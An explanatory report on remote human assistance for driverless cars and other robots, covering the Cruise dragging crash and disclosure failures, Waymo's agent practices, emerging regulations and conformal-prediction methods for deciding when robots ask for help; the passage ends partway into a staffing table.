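By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders and some of those about to brief officials, had received information that the car had dragged the woman. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case officials asked about it, but nobody from Cruise raised it at the meeting.

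Cruise planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. Wood showed it from his home computer, and during the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's DMV, his internet connection kept freezing or blanking the picture. When the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire departments that afternoon, officials noticed the movement and asked about it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day but did not send it to the DMV until ten days later.

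The DMV says it saw only footage ending at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended the meeting remember Wood playing the full version, and an examination of his computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concludes that Cruise probably tried to show the full version, and that it should have explained the dragging whichever version played.

Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the first report, which two senior staff approved, and filed the second without review. Cruise also continued to tell reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although senior communications staff knew this was wrong.

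Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive. But some of the messages are damning. According to Luu, Fenrick wrote to a colleague after the DMV meeting that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". The message shows she knew officials had missed an important fact, and nobody corrected them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused driverless operations everywhere two days later. Vogt resigned, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty over its crash reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a Justice Department case over a false report.

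Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. After every crash with an injury, a company could send regulators the complete recording, the remote assistance log and a plain written statement of every movement the car made after first contact. The company would then rely less on the judgement of whoever gives the briefing.

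### The recall and the decision to keep driving

On the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick software fix. Vogt and West refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". So the fleet kept driving for more than three weeks with software that could make the same mistake. Cruise might have been able to keep the cars in service more safely by switching off the pullover after any contact with a possible person, though the cars would then have blocked a few more lanes.

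Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to NHTSA on 2 November, covered the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise had used the software in its driverless cars since October 2021. A fault in it could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of the car.

After reviewing past driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles at the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, although a single crash isn't enough to establish which rate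 is right.

A risk this rare becomes serious in a large fleet. Waymo was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, and at that rate the same flaw would lead to such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks. Vogt called the crash extremely rare, which may have been accurate per mile, but that was a poor reason for a company that intended to grow to leave its software unchanged.

Cruise said that with its updated software, the car would have stayed stopped on 2 October. It had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service. The recall report does not specify whether the update made the software better at locating an impact or made the cars stay stopped after more kinds of impact. The second would be safer, because it would also work when the software gets the location wrong.

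### Santa Monica, January 2026

A Waymo car handled a collision with a child much better than the Cruise car handled its collision, at least in the order of events. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica was driving empty at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queued on the other side of the street and hurried across between that car and the one ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight.

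The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane while an agent called 911, which Cruise's agents apparently never did. It later moved to the side of the road, where the Cruise car had been trying to go, but only after the girl had left its path and with the agent's directions.

This case was far easier than the one in San Francisco. It happened in daylight, only one vehicle hit the girl, and she was soon visible on the pavement, so the agent could easily tell that she wasn't under the car. The NTSB does not report how long the car waited, or whether its software would have kept it there if no agent had answered. To prove that its cars reliably stay stopped after a collision, a company would need to test cases in which the car loses track of the person, using dummies under and beside the vehicle.

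NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on 28 January and has not finished it. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The investigation also covers Waymo's response after the impact, so it may show whether the car stayed still because of a fixed rule or because its software happened to interpret this collision correctly.

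## Qualifying and overseeing the people who answer

No federal standards govern the kind of work the agent in Santa Monica did, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complains. So American companies largely decide for themselves who is fit to do it.

### What the companies require

Waymo described its hiring checks in the most detail. According to its letter to Markey, applicants need a driving licence and at least five years with a clean driving record. They also undergo a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Every three months, 45% of the agents take a random drug and alcohol test. If Waymo picks agents independently each time, about 9% of them go a year without a random test.

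The table lists what the seven companies told Markey and his staff. A dash marks details that a company left out.

| Company | Driving licence | Training | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, with five years of driving history | Coursework, shadowing, hands-on practice | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | US | Multi-day course, simulations, supervised sessions with real vehicles | 8 hours 15 minutes |
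| Motional | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days | – |
| Nuro | US, with a clean record | – | – |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | Classroom, driving, simulations | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | US or Philippine, with a clean record | Lectures, shadowing, simulations, supervised live work | Typically 9 hours |
| Zoox | Valid licence | Follows California's training rules | – |

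The length of training is a poor measure of its quality. Cruise's agents trained for two weeks in 2023 and Motional's train for about 60 days, but neither company published error rates that would show whether the longer training helps. Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and they recertify every six months. These requirements are a better safeguard than a fixed number of training days if the test is hard enough for some people to fail, but none of the letters includes a pass rate.

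The companies also treat mistakes differently. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. Aurora investigates whether its tools or procedures contributed to the mistake, and promises not to punish staff who report safety concerns, according to Interiano. Waymo's rule quickly removes someone who has misunderstood a traffic law, but it also gives agents a reason to keep quiet about mistakes that nobody else has noticed. A company could retrain agents who report their own mistakes without counting those mistakes in their performance scores.

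Companies do not agree on how long an agent can work well. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Any of these companies could use its session logs to check whether wrong answers become more common late in a shift, but none gave Markey such figures.

### Dividing authority by task

Waymo enforces its division of work through software that gives each agent access only to the tools they are certified to use, and agents can't change these permissions. Only the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This presumably refers to the 2 mph tool for getting a car onto the shoulder, since ordinary agents also suggest paths to stopped cars.

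Dividing authority this way means that few people need the most expensive training. An agent who checks for litter does not have to know how to talk to a paramedic. The division also limits the damage from a stolen login, because an intruder using an ordinary agent's account could not open the specialist tools.

The Event Response Team has less authority over collisions than its role suggests. Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. Pulling over after contact with a person would conflict with the rule that the car should stay still until a human has found that person. The Waymo in Santa Monica stayed in its lane at first, so the design may include exceptions, but Waymo did not mention any in its letter.

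Sorting requests by difficulty can also put a dangerous question among the easy ones. The question in the Austin school-bus case looked simple and needed only a one-word reply, but a wrong answer could have killed a child. Waymo has not disclosed whether the agent who answered belonged to its Event Response Team. A company should assign requests by how much harm a wrong answer could do, even if that means sending some easy questions to its most experienced people.

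### The dispute over agents in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. None of the other six companies uses agents abroad. Using overseas agents has critics in both parties, including the Republican congressman Buddy Carter.

Markey objects that these agents have not passed an American driving test, that foreign laws may govern the data they handle, and that distance adds delay. The extra delay is the weakest of his objections, at about 0.2 seconds per exchange.

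Waymo replies that it trains its Philippine agents on local American road rules and continuously verifies their licences. The agents need upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European scale). Outside vendors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision, and the agents do not handle collisions.

An American licence is only a rough guide to whether an agent knows the right rules, because each state sets its own traffic law. An agent who learned to drive in Michigan may never have studied Texas law. Motional employs a few agents who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, and Markey's report accepts this as a different case. That seems right, but it shows that the ability to drive is not what matters most. Companies could test every agent on the traffic rules of each state they serve, wherever the agent works. Waymo did not tell Markey whether its certification tests do this.

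The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so that mistake is not evidence against overseas work, but it also doesn't show that the Philippine agents are equally good.

Waymo could test whether error rates differ between the two countries by showing agents in both the same recorded scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 answers from each group. With roughly 35 agents on duty in each country, one test scene per agent per hour would produce that many in less than three days. A longer trial would be wiser because a few weak agents could distort the result.

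The objection about data is harder to test. Waymo requires agents to use company devices and secure logins, and it bans personal electronics from the operations floor. These measures make leaks less likely, but they don't change which country's laws apply to the centre. Agents who check whether a Waymo is occupied or clean presumably look inside it, whereas Motional gives its agents no access to cabin cameras or audio. Waymo could reserve views of the cabin for its American agents, although those agents could misuse the footage too.

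Overseas centres could cover American nights with agents working during their own waking hours, a possible advantage that neither side raised with the other. A shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in San Francisco falls in the afternoon and evening in the Philippines. Waymo has not disclosed which centre covers which hours, and the benefit disappears if Philippine agents also work through the American day.

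Whether remote agents work for a vendor may matter more than which country they work in. After the 2023 Cruise crash, investigators could not interview two of the contract agents. Vendor contracts should therefore require agents to preserve their records and speak to investigators, even after they leave the job.

### How agents make mistakes

A remote agent joins a scene in the middle. A driver who has been watching the street for several minutes knows that a police officer waved the last car through, but an agent who has just connected may see only a stationary car and an officer. A busy agent may not rewind the video, so the software could start each difficult session with a few seconds of replay.

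Pressure to answer quickly makes this worse. Waymo and Motional measure how long agents take, which is useful for questions about cones, where a slow answer blocks traffic and a mistake usually does little harm. For questions about a school bus or a person near the car, the company should score only whether the answer was right.

Agents who approve one sound plan after another may also stop looking for faults. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 when volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images much like baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These percentages may not apply to street scenes, but the problem probably does. If only one plan in 500 is wrong, an agent may go several shifts without seeing a bad one.

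Showing remote assistants recorded scenes with known faults would expose them to bad plans more often. This would probably solve only part of the problem, since Wolfe's volunteers still missed 16% of the tools when one in ten images contained a tool.

Long idle periods are a particular problem for small fleets. In the earlier staffing example, the agents for 40 cars are busy only 24% of the time. They are unlikely to miss a request, because the software assigns it to them, but their attention may have drifted. May Mobility blocks web browsing and keeps phones out of reach, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Recorded scenes would also help by giving idle agents something relevant to do.

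Remote assistance has much less direct evidence than remote driving. The simulator experiments by Neumeier and colleagues and by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested people who drove continuously, and did not measure how accurately someone answers a question about a street they have just seen for the first time. A useful experiment would give agents the same scenes with and without a replay, a time limit and a proposed plan, then compare their errors.

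### What the TÜV SÜD audit can show

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors examined training and daily practice, and spent several days at a remote assistance centre. They also checked cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

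An outside review is better evidence than Waymo's word alone. Reviewers can confirm that training takes place, that agents use only the tools they are certified for, and that their work follows the written procedures. If the programme existed mainly on paper, a visit of several days would probably reveal that.

It is much weaker evidence that agents give correct answers. Waymo's summary includes no error rate, waiting time or number of sessions reviewed. The benchmark also comes from the industry, and Aurora told Markey that it had led the effort to create the definitions. Following an industry standard, which may well be sound, proves only that a company does what its peers consider good practice.

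The San Francisco blackout and the wrong answer in Austin followed the audit within weeks. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's first-responder programme, whose hotline later kept a dispatcher on the line for 53 minutes. These failures don't prove that the auditors did poor work, because a programme can follow its procedures on an ordinary day and still fail under an untested load.

In a stronger audit, auditors would replay as many requests as a blackout produces through the centre and measure the waits. They could also select several hundred past sessions themselves, judge the scenes without seeing the agents' answers, and publish how often they disagreed with the agents.

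### What the law requires

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted regulations that set licensing, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Some provisions took effect immediately and others in stages. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires companies with deployed vehicles to meet the same staff requirements as companies still testing. A driverless company's safety case must also explain what triggers a request for assistance, what data agents see and how they are trained.

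California will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in the state, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

The new law may not affect Waymo's centres in the Philippines, although Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) mentions the company's overseas staff when explaining the rule. The California DMV distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, much as J3016 does. If the new law does too, it would not cover Waymo's Philippine agents. It would cover Tesla's agents when they drive a car, but they already work in the United States.

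Congress has several proposals but has not set a federal standard for remote staff:

- The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for driverless trucks to work in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Unlike California's law, it names assistants explicitly.
- The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February, would override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could remove some of California's rules.
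- Markey's promised bill on latency would also cover reporting and the agents' location and qualifications, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

A revised Washington, DC, bill of November 2026 would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set the ratio of operators to vehicles, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

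A fixed ratio of agents to vehicles is crude because small fleets need more agents per vehicle. Under the assumptions of the Cruise example, 200 cars on the road need 12 agents to answer 98% of requests within three seconds, or one for every 17 cars, while 4,000 cars need one for every 29. A ratio of one to 20 would give the small fleet ten agents, and about 8% of its requests would wait longer than three seconds. The large fleet would have to employ 61 more agents than it needs. A limit on waiting times would suit both fleets better, though a ratio is easier for an inspector to check.

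Trial guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. If every car counted, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people under that ratio instead of about 70. Huang (2026) reports in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that a mandatory Chinese national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles was going through approval in July 2026.

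Germany regulates the person's powers and qualifications instead. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervision", a human who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. A 2022 ordinance required this person to have a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. An engineering degree may help someone diagnose a fault, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice a folded stop arm on a screen.

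Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The government plans the full regulations for 2027, and Uber and Wayve's rides in London still have licensed drivers on board, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

### The records an outsider would need

Rules on licences and training control who answers, but they can't show whether the answers are good. To judge that, a regulator or researcher would need five kinds of record from each company:

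- **Requests:** how many the vehicles send per mile, how many an agent answers, and how many answers change the vehicle's plan.
- **Waiting times:** the time from request to answer, including the slowest 1%, with separate figures for vehicles that block traffic.
- **Wrong answers:** the error rate for each type of request and each centre, together with how reviewers chose the sessions they checked.
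- **Refused advice:** how often the ADS rejects an answer, how often it was right to do so, and how many wrong answers it followed.
- **Recoveries:** how many vehicles needed a field crew or a first responder, and how long each had been stuck.

The public will get some of the last group. California's new rules require reports on immobilised vehicles and system failures. From July 2028, companies must also give the state quarterly records of how quickly their technicians reach stranded cars, and the DMV must publish a summary for each company. The federal AV Safety Data Act would add reports of unplanned stoppages, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

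Wrong answers and refused advice should come next. A city can count some of these cases without the company's help because other drivers can see a stalled car. But a wrong answer that hurts nobody may be recorded only in the company's logs, and reviewing such cases is the best chance to correct the problem before someone is injured.

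## Applying the method to other robots

Makers of other robots must also decide when a robot should ask for help and whom it should ask, but under different conditions. Remote assistance suits robotaxis because a stopped car is usually safe, traffic rules are public, and driving is one fairly narrow task. It also depends on good mobile coverage, fleets large enough to share agents, and trained staff. The table gives a rough judgement of how far these conditions hold for four other kinds of robot.

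| Condition | Pavement delivery | Hospital delivery | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is usually safe | Yes, except on a road crossing | Yes, away from doorways and fire routes | Yes | Depends on what the robot is holding |
| Public rulebook | Partly, and it varies by city | No, each hospital adds its own rules | No, but one employer sets the rules | No, and most rules are unwritten |
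| One narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good connectivity | Usually | Usually, with gaps in lifts | Yes | Depends on the home's Wi-Fi |
| Large fleet | Yes | Rarely at one site | Often | Yes, but one robot per home |
| Trained staff | Yes | Nearby, but busy with patients | Yes, on site | At the maker, not in the home |

Warehouses meet most of the conditions but probably need remote assistance least, because a trained worker can walk over to a stuck robot. Remote assistance is most useful when the nearest qualified person is far away or busy with something more important.

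### Pavement delivery robots

Delivery robots are the closest match to robotaxis, and their makers use a similar arrangement. Serve Robotics operates 2,000 of them in 20 cities. They make most deliveries on their own but request help from a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the street when they get stuck or someone attacks them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). Its competitor Coco Robotics once had people drive its robots remotely for entire trips, as McClure (2026) reports in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. At most delivery companies, supervisors now step in only when needed.

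Remote driving is less risky at low speeds. Coco's delivery robots travel at up to 5 mph, slow down when a pedestrian comes near and stop if someone gets too close, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). At 5 mph, a robot covers only 1.1 metres during a half-second delay. A delivery company therefore has less reason than a robotaxi company to forbid remote driving on safety grounds, though the labour cost is still a good reason to avoid it.

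A stopped delivery robot can still be in the way. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* mentions robots stuck in snow and critics who complain that the machines block people in wheelchairs. In Miami, a diner watched two robots block each other until one backed out. If two such robots belong to different companies, neither company's agents can command both, so it would help if each robot could reverse a short way without asking an agent. Serious trouble may be uncommon, though. Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, gets few complaints.

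Coco also reduces repeated problems by sharing what its robots find. When one robot meets a fallen branch or scooter, the company adds the obstruction to its map and the next robot takes another route. Waymo's staff do something similar when they mark a region as blacked out. A mistake on Coco's map would also affect many robots, but they would usually only have to take a detour.

The work on the street is harder to reduce. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026) describes a Serve wrangler who starts before dawn, checks the robots' batteries, sensors and bodywork, and loads 27 of them into a truck. Wranglers also rescue robots that get stuck or fall over. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, calls these "the kind of jobs that scale with the robots". A larger fleet needs fewer remote agents per robot, but the number of rescues grows roughly in proportion to the fleet.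 Coco was aiming for a sevenfold increase to 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. Comparing Serve's or Coco's fleet with Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent would also require knowing how many remote pilots are on duty.

The rules for pavement robots are less settled than traffic law. Kashani says more than 20 states broadly permit the robots, while cities add their own limits on speed, weight and streets. Glendale, California, has imposed a moratorium, and Chicago has banned further expansion. An agent who helps robots in several cities can't be expected to remember all of this, so the software should show the local rules beside the video.

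### Home robots and the camera feed

Human help for the best-known home robot, NEO, is closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. NEO is a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000. If it doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through the task, according to the company's launch statement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The expert wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through two cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements (SMARTmania, *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, in Czech).

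In an early press test, NEO was slow even with a person controlling it. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

1X has not specified which of NEO's functions will be autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop. The company promised that the robot would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. DroneXL (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal's test, wrote that folding laundry, loading the dishwasher and every other task still needed a remote operator. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in California in April 2026. The first robots would go to the company's own laboratory and home tests, and customer shipments were planned for later in the year.

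The launch statement gives no estimate of how often owners will need an expert, but even modest use would require a large staff. 1X says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, and each expert spent 35 hours a week controlling robots, the company would need about 286 experts, or one for every 35 robots. If each owner booked an hour a day, it would need 2,000. Appointments are easier to plan for than robotaxi requests because the company can spread them out and keep its experts busy nearly all the time, but they don't help a robot that gets stuck between appointments.

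An opinion piece in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely. That may well be the more realistic business for now, but it would make privacy a permanent problem rather than a temporary one.

A robotaxi mostly films public streets, whereas NEO's cameras film the inside of someone's home, and the operator can also hear what people there are saying, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X requires the owner to admit the operator to each session, and lights on the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture and let owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face leaves the letters on the table visible, and that NEO can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

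These safeguards make quick assistance harder. If a robot gets stuck while its owner is out, a remote agent can't look at the scene until the owner approves, and approval could take hours. For many questions, the owner is the right person to ask anyway. A remote expert can see two cupboards but can't know which one the family uses for glasses. The robot could send the owner a short written question with a cropped picture of the glass, so nobody at the company would have to see the kitchen.

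### When stopping is dangerous

The safe stop is the hardest condition to replace. If a robot freezes while lifting a patient out of bed, the patient is left suspended, and if it cuts power to its motors, it may drop the patient. A robot holding a hot pan can burn someone while it waits for an answer. Even holding still after contact, which is right for a car that may have a person underneath, could be wrong for a robot arm that is pressing someone against a wall.

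For each step of such a task, designers should therefore define a safe state and a way for the robot to reach it without help. The lifting robot might lower the patient back onto the bed, and the cooking robot might put the pan down and turn off the heat. The robot should start a step only if it can finish or undo it alone. If a lift takes 20 seconds and an answer takes a minute, the robot has to ask any questions about the sling or the destination, and get the answers, before it starts the lift. While the patient is in the air, only a trained person in the room can help in time.

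If designers can't find a safe state for a task, the sensible choice is to forbid the task. 1X will block cooking entirely at first, according to SMARTmania, so its robot won't handle hot pans.

### Asking when several actions remain

A general-purpose robot also has a problem that a robotaxi rarely has, because people give it instructions in ordinary language. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use the example "place the bowl in the microwave", said to a robot that sees a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their method, KnowNo, decides when a robot that plans with a large language model should ask what the person meant:

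1. The language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is correct, and the software records the probability it assigns to each letter.
3. The software removes every option with a probability below a threshold.
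4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate. The engineers collect *N* example scenarios and label the correct option in each. They give every example a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. To limit the error rate to *ε*, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

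(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

If that score is *q*, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the position is 341. If the 341st score is 0.8 (an invented number), the threshold is 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 92%, only that option remains, and the robot goes ahead.

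The guarantee depends on how a new scenario's score ranks among the example scores. If the scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 possible positions. The chance that it falls no higher than the 341st score is at least 341/401, or 85%, and in those cases the correct option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A weak model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 in the kitchen test, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

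They also adjusted the threshold so the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covered the whole task.

The table shows the results of two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

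| Result | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Trials with human help | 92% | 67% |
| Task completed if the robot never asks | 38% | 51% |

A simpler rule adds options until their total probability passes a set level. With this rule, the robot needed help in every sorting trial and 81% of kitchen trials to get the same share of correct plans as with KnowNo. KnowNo's help rates are still very high, but the tests deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so these rates don't show how often a robot would ask for help in ordinary use.

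The kitchen result also shows a limit of KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target.

The method also assumes that people answer correctly, which the agent in Austin did not. If people chose the wrong option 2% of the time and helped in 67% of trials, their mistakes would cause about 1.3% of tasks to fail. That hardly matters when the method already allows 15% of tasks to fail, but it is 13 times the limit for a hospital that could accept only 0.1%.

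Such a strict limit also needs more data. With 400 examples, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%, unless the robot keeps every option and always asks. A limit of 0.1% takes at least 999 examples, all from the kind of place where the robot will work.

Finally, the guarantee is an average over all scenarios, and bringing the wrong drink counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A robot could meet its target while making most of its mistakes in the dangerous cases. Dangerous actions therefore need their own calibration or a fixed rule, like the one for school buses.

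### What has followed KnowNo

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption of perfect execution. The robot's control software proposes ten possible movements, and another model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then describes the results and judges which one fits the instruction, or chooses "none of the above". Conformal prediction again removes the unlikely options. If several results remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and learns from the correction.

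This distinction is useful for staffing, because a question takes seconds and a takeover may take minutes. When a real robot arm sorted cups into bins, people had to intervene in about 6% of steps with the new system, compared with 16% for a method that requests help when several trained models disagree, one of the signals *PATO* used. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because it counts each clarifying question as a single step, however long the person takes to answer.

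Yuan and colleagues also explain why an overconfident model can make a robot ask too often. If the model frequently gives the correct option a tiny probability, calibration sets a very low threshold, which many wrong options also pass. To fix this, they have the model first list what the user might mean. For the instruction "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list has to include the possibility that the user is left-handed before the model judges the movements.

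Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate the threshold for asking for help on whether the whole task succeeds. For models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, they train a predictor to estimate how far each movement is from what an expert would do. They then run a set of practice tasks at many thresholds, discard every threshold that doesn't clearly meet the required success rate, and choose the remaining one at which the robot asks least often.

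In simulation, the system met its target in 11 of 12 settings and asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points on average, depending on the model. With one model, asking for help raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%, while asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. But the targets were only 35% to 80%, and the expert was another trained program rather than a person. Testing every threshold would also be much slower with real robots.

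When Liu and colleagues add expert corrections to the robot's memory, its behaviour changes and the old threshold no longer carries a guarantee, so they recalibrate with new tasks. A company that sends out new software every month would need to recalibrate every month too.

Researchers disagree about whether conformal prediction is the best basis for such requests. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to recognise when a robot needs help, based on patterns of uncertainty over time, and treats conformal prediction as a useful diagnostic baseline. None of these methods has had a test as demanding as running a robotaxi fleet on public roads.

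### A hospital robot at a no-entry door

Serve recently acquired Moxi, a robot with arms that delivers supplies inside hospitals. Suppose such a robot is taking medicines to a ward and finds a temporary "No entry" sign on the doors. It could open the doors, but the sign forbids it, so it is in the same position as a rule-blocked vehicle. The sign may protect a patient with a weak immune system, or a cleaner may have forgotten to take it down.

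A remote agent can read the sign but can't tell from a picture whether it still applies, while the nurse in charge of the ward can. A school bus is different because the traffic code is public and the signals are visible. The agent should therefore handle the robot's route, and only ward staff should be able to permit entry. Requiring both also provides the corroboration needed to lift a safety-critical rule. The times in the table are only suggestions.

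| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | "Who has confirmed that this robot may enter the ward now?" |
| Evidence sent | A sharp picture of the sign, live video of the doors with faces blurred, the robot's location, its load and deadline, and other routes |
| Permitted answers | "Nobody, wait", "Nobody, use another route", "Nobody, return the load" or "The ward, enter once" |
| On-board veto | The robot stays out if someone is in the doorway, a warning light is on, hospital records list the ward as closed, or the permission is over a minute old |
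| Time limit | Two minutes for an agent to take up the request and five minutes in total, but 30 seconds in total for urgent medicines |
| Fallback | The robot waits in a marked bay away from the doors, then returns the load if no permitted route is open |
| Next person to call | The nurse in charge, then a porter who carries the load by hand |

The wording makes "nobody" the natural answer for an agent who hasn't checked, so a careless reply leaves the robot outside. To choose "The ward, enter once", the agent has to call the nurse, who confirms on the ward's own screen.

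The veto has the same weakness as the check in Austin, because the robot's sensors can't detect an infection risk. The robot therefore also consults the hospital's records, which don't depend on what the agent or the nurse believes. If the records are out of date, usually either the robot keeps waiting or the nurse makes the decision.

Of the three options compared earlier, this rule excludes proceeding and leaves the robot only asking and parking. Parking does little harm when the load is clean linen, but a late dose of medicine could harm a patient, so the robot calls a person much sooner to carry an urgent load. It never enters merely because time is short. If the connection fails, the robot goes to the bay and shows an alarm on its own screen. A porter's regular round should include the bays.

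The questions also take up nurses' time. If one request in ten concerned a closed ward, a fleet that sent 25 requests an hour would interrupt a nurse two or three times an hour. The hospital could avoid most of these interruptions by letting staff tell the robots when they put up a sign.

### Staffing a fleet of 50

Suppose the hospital has 50 robots, each robot requests help once every two hours, and a session lasts 90 seconds on average. The robots send 25 requests an hour, so the offered load is 25 × 90 / 3,600 = 0.625. Erlang's formula shows why one agent isn't enough, even though that agent could do all the work and be free more than a third of the time.

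| Agents | Robots per agent | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Chance of waiting over two minutes |
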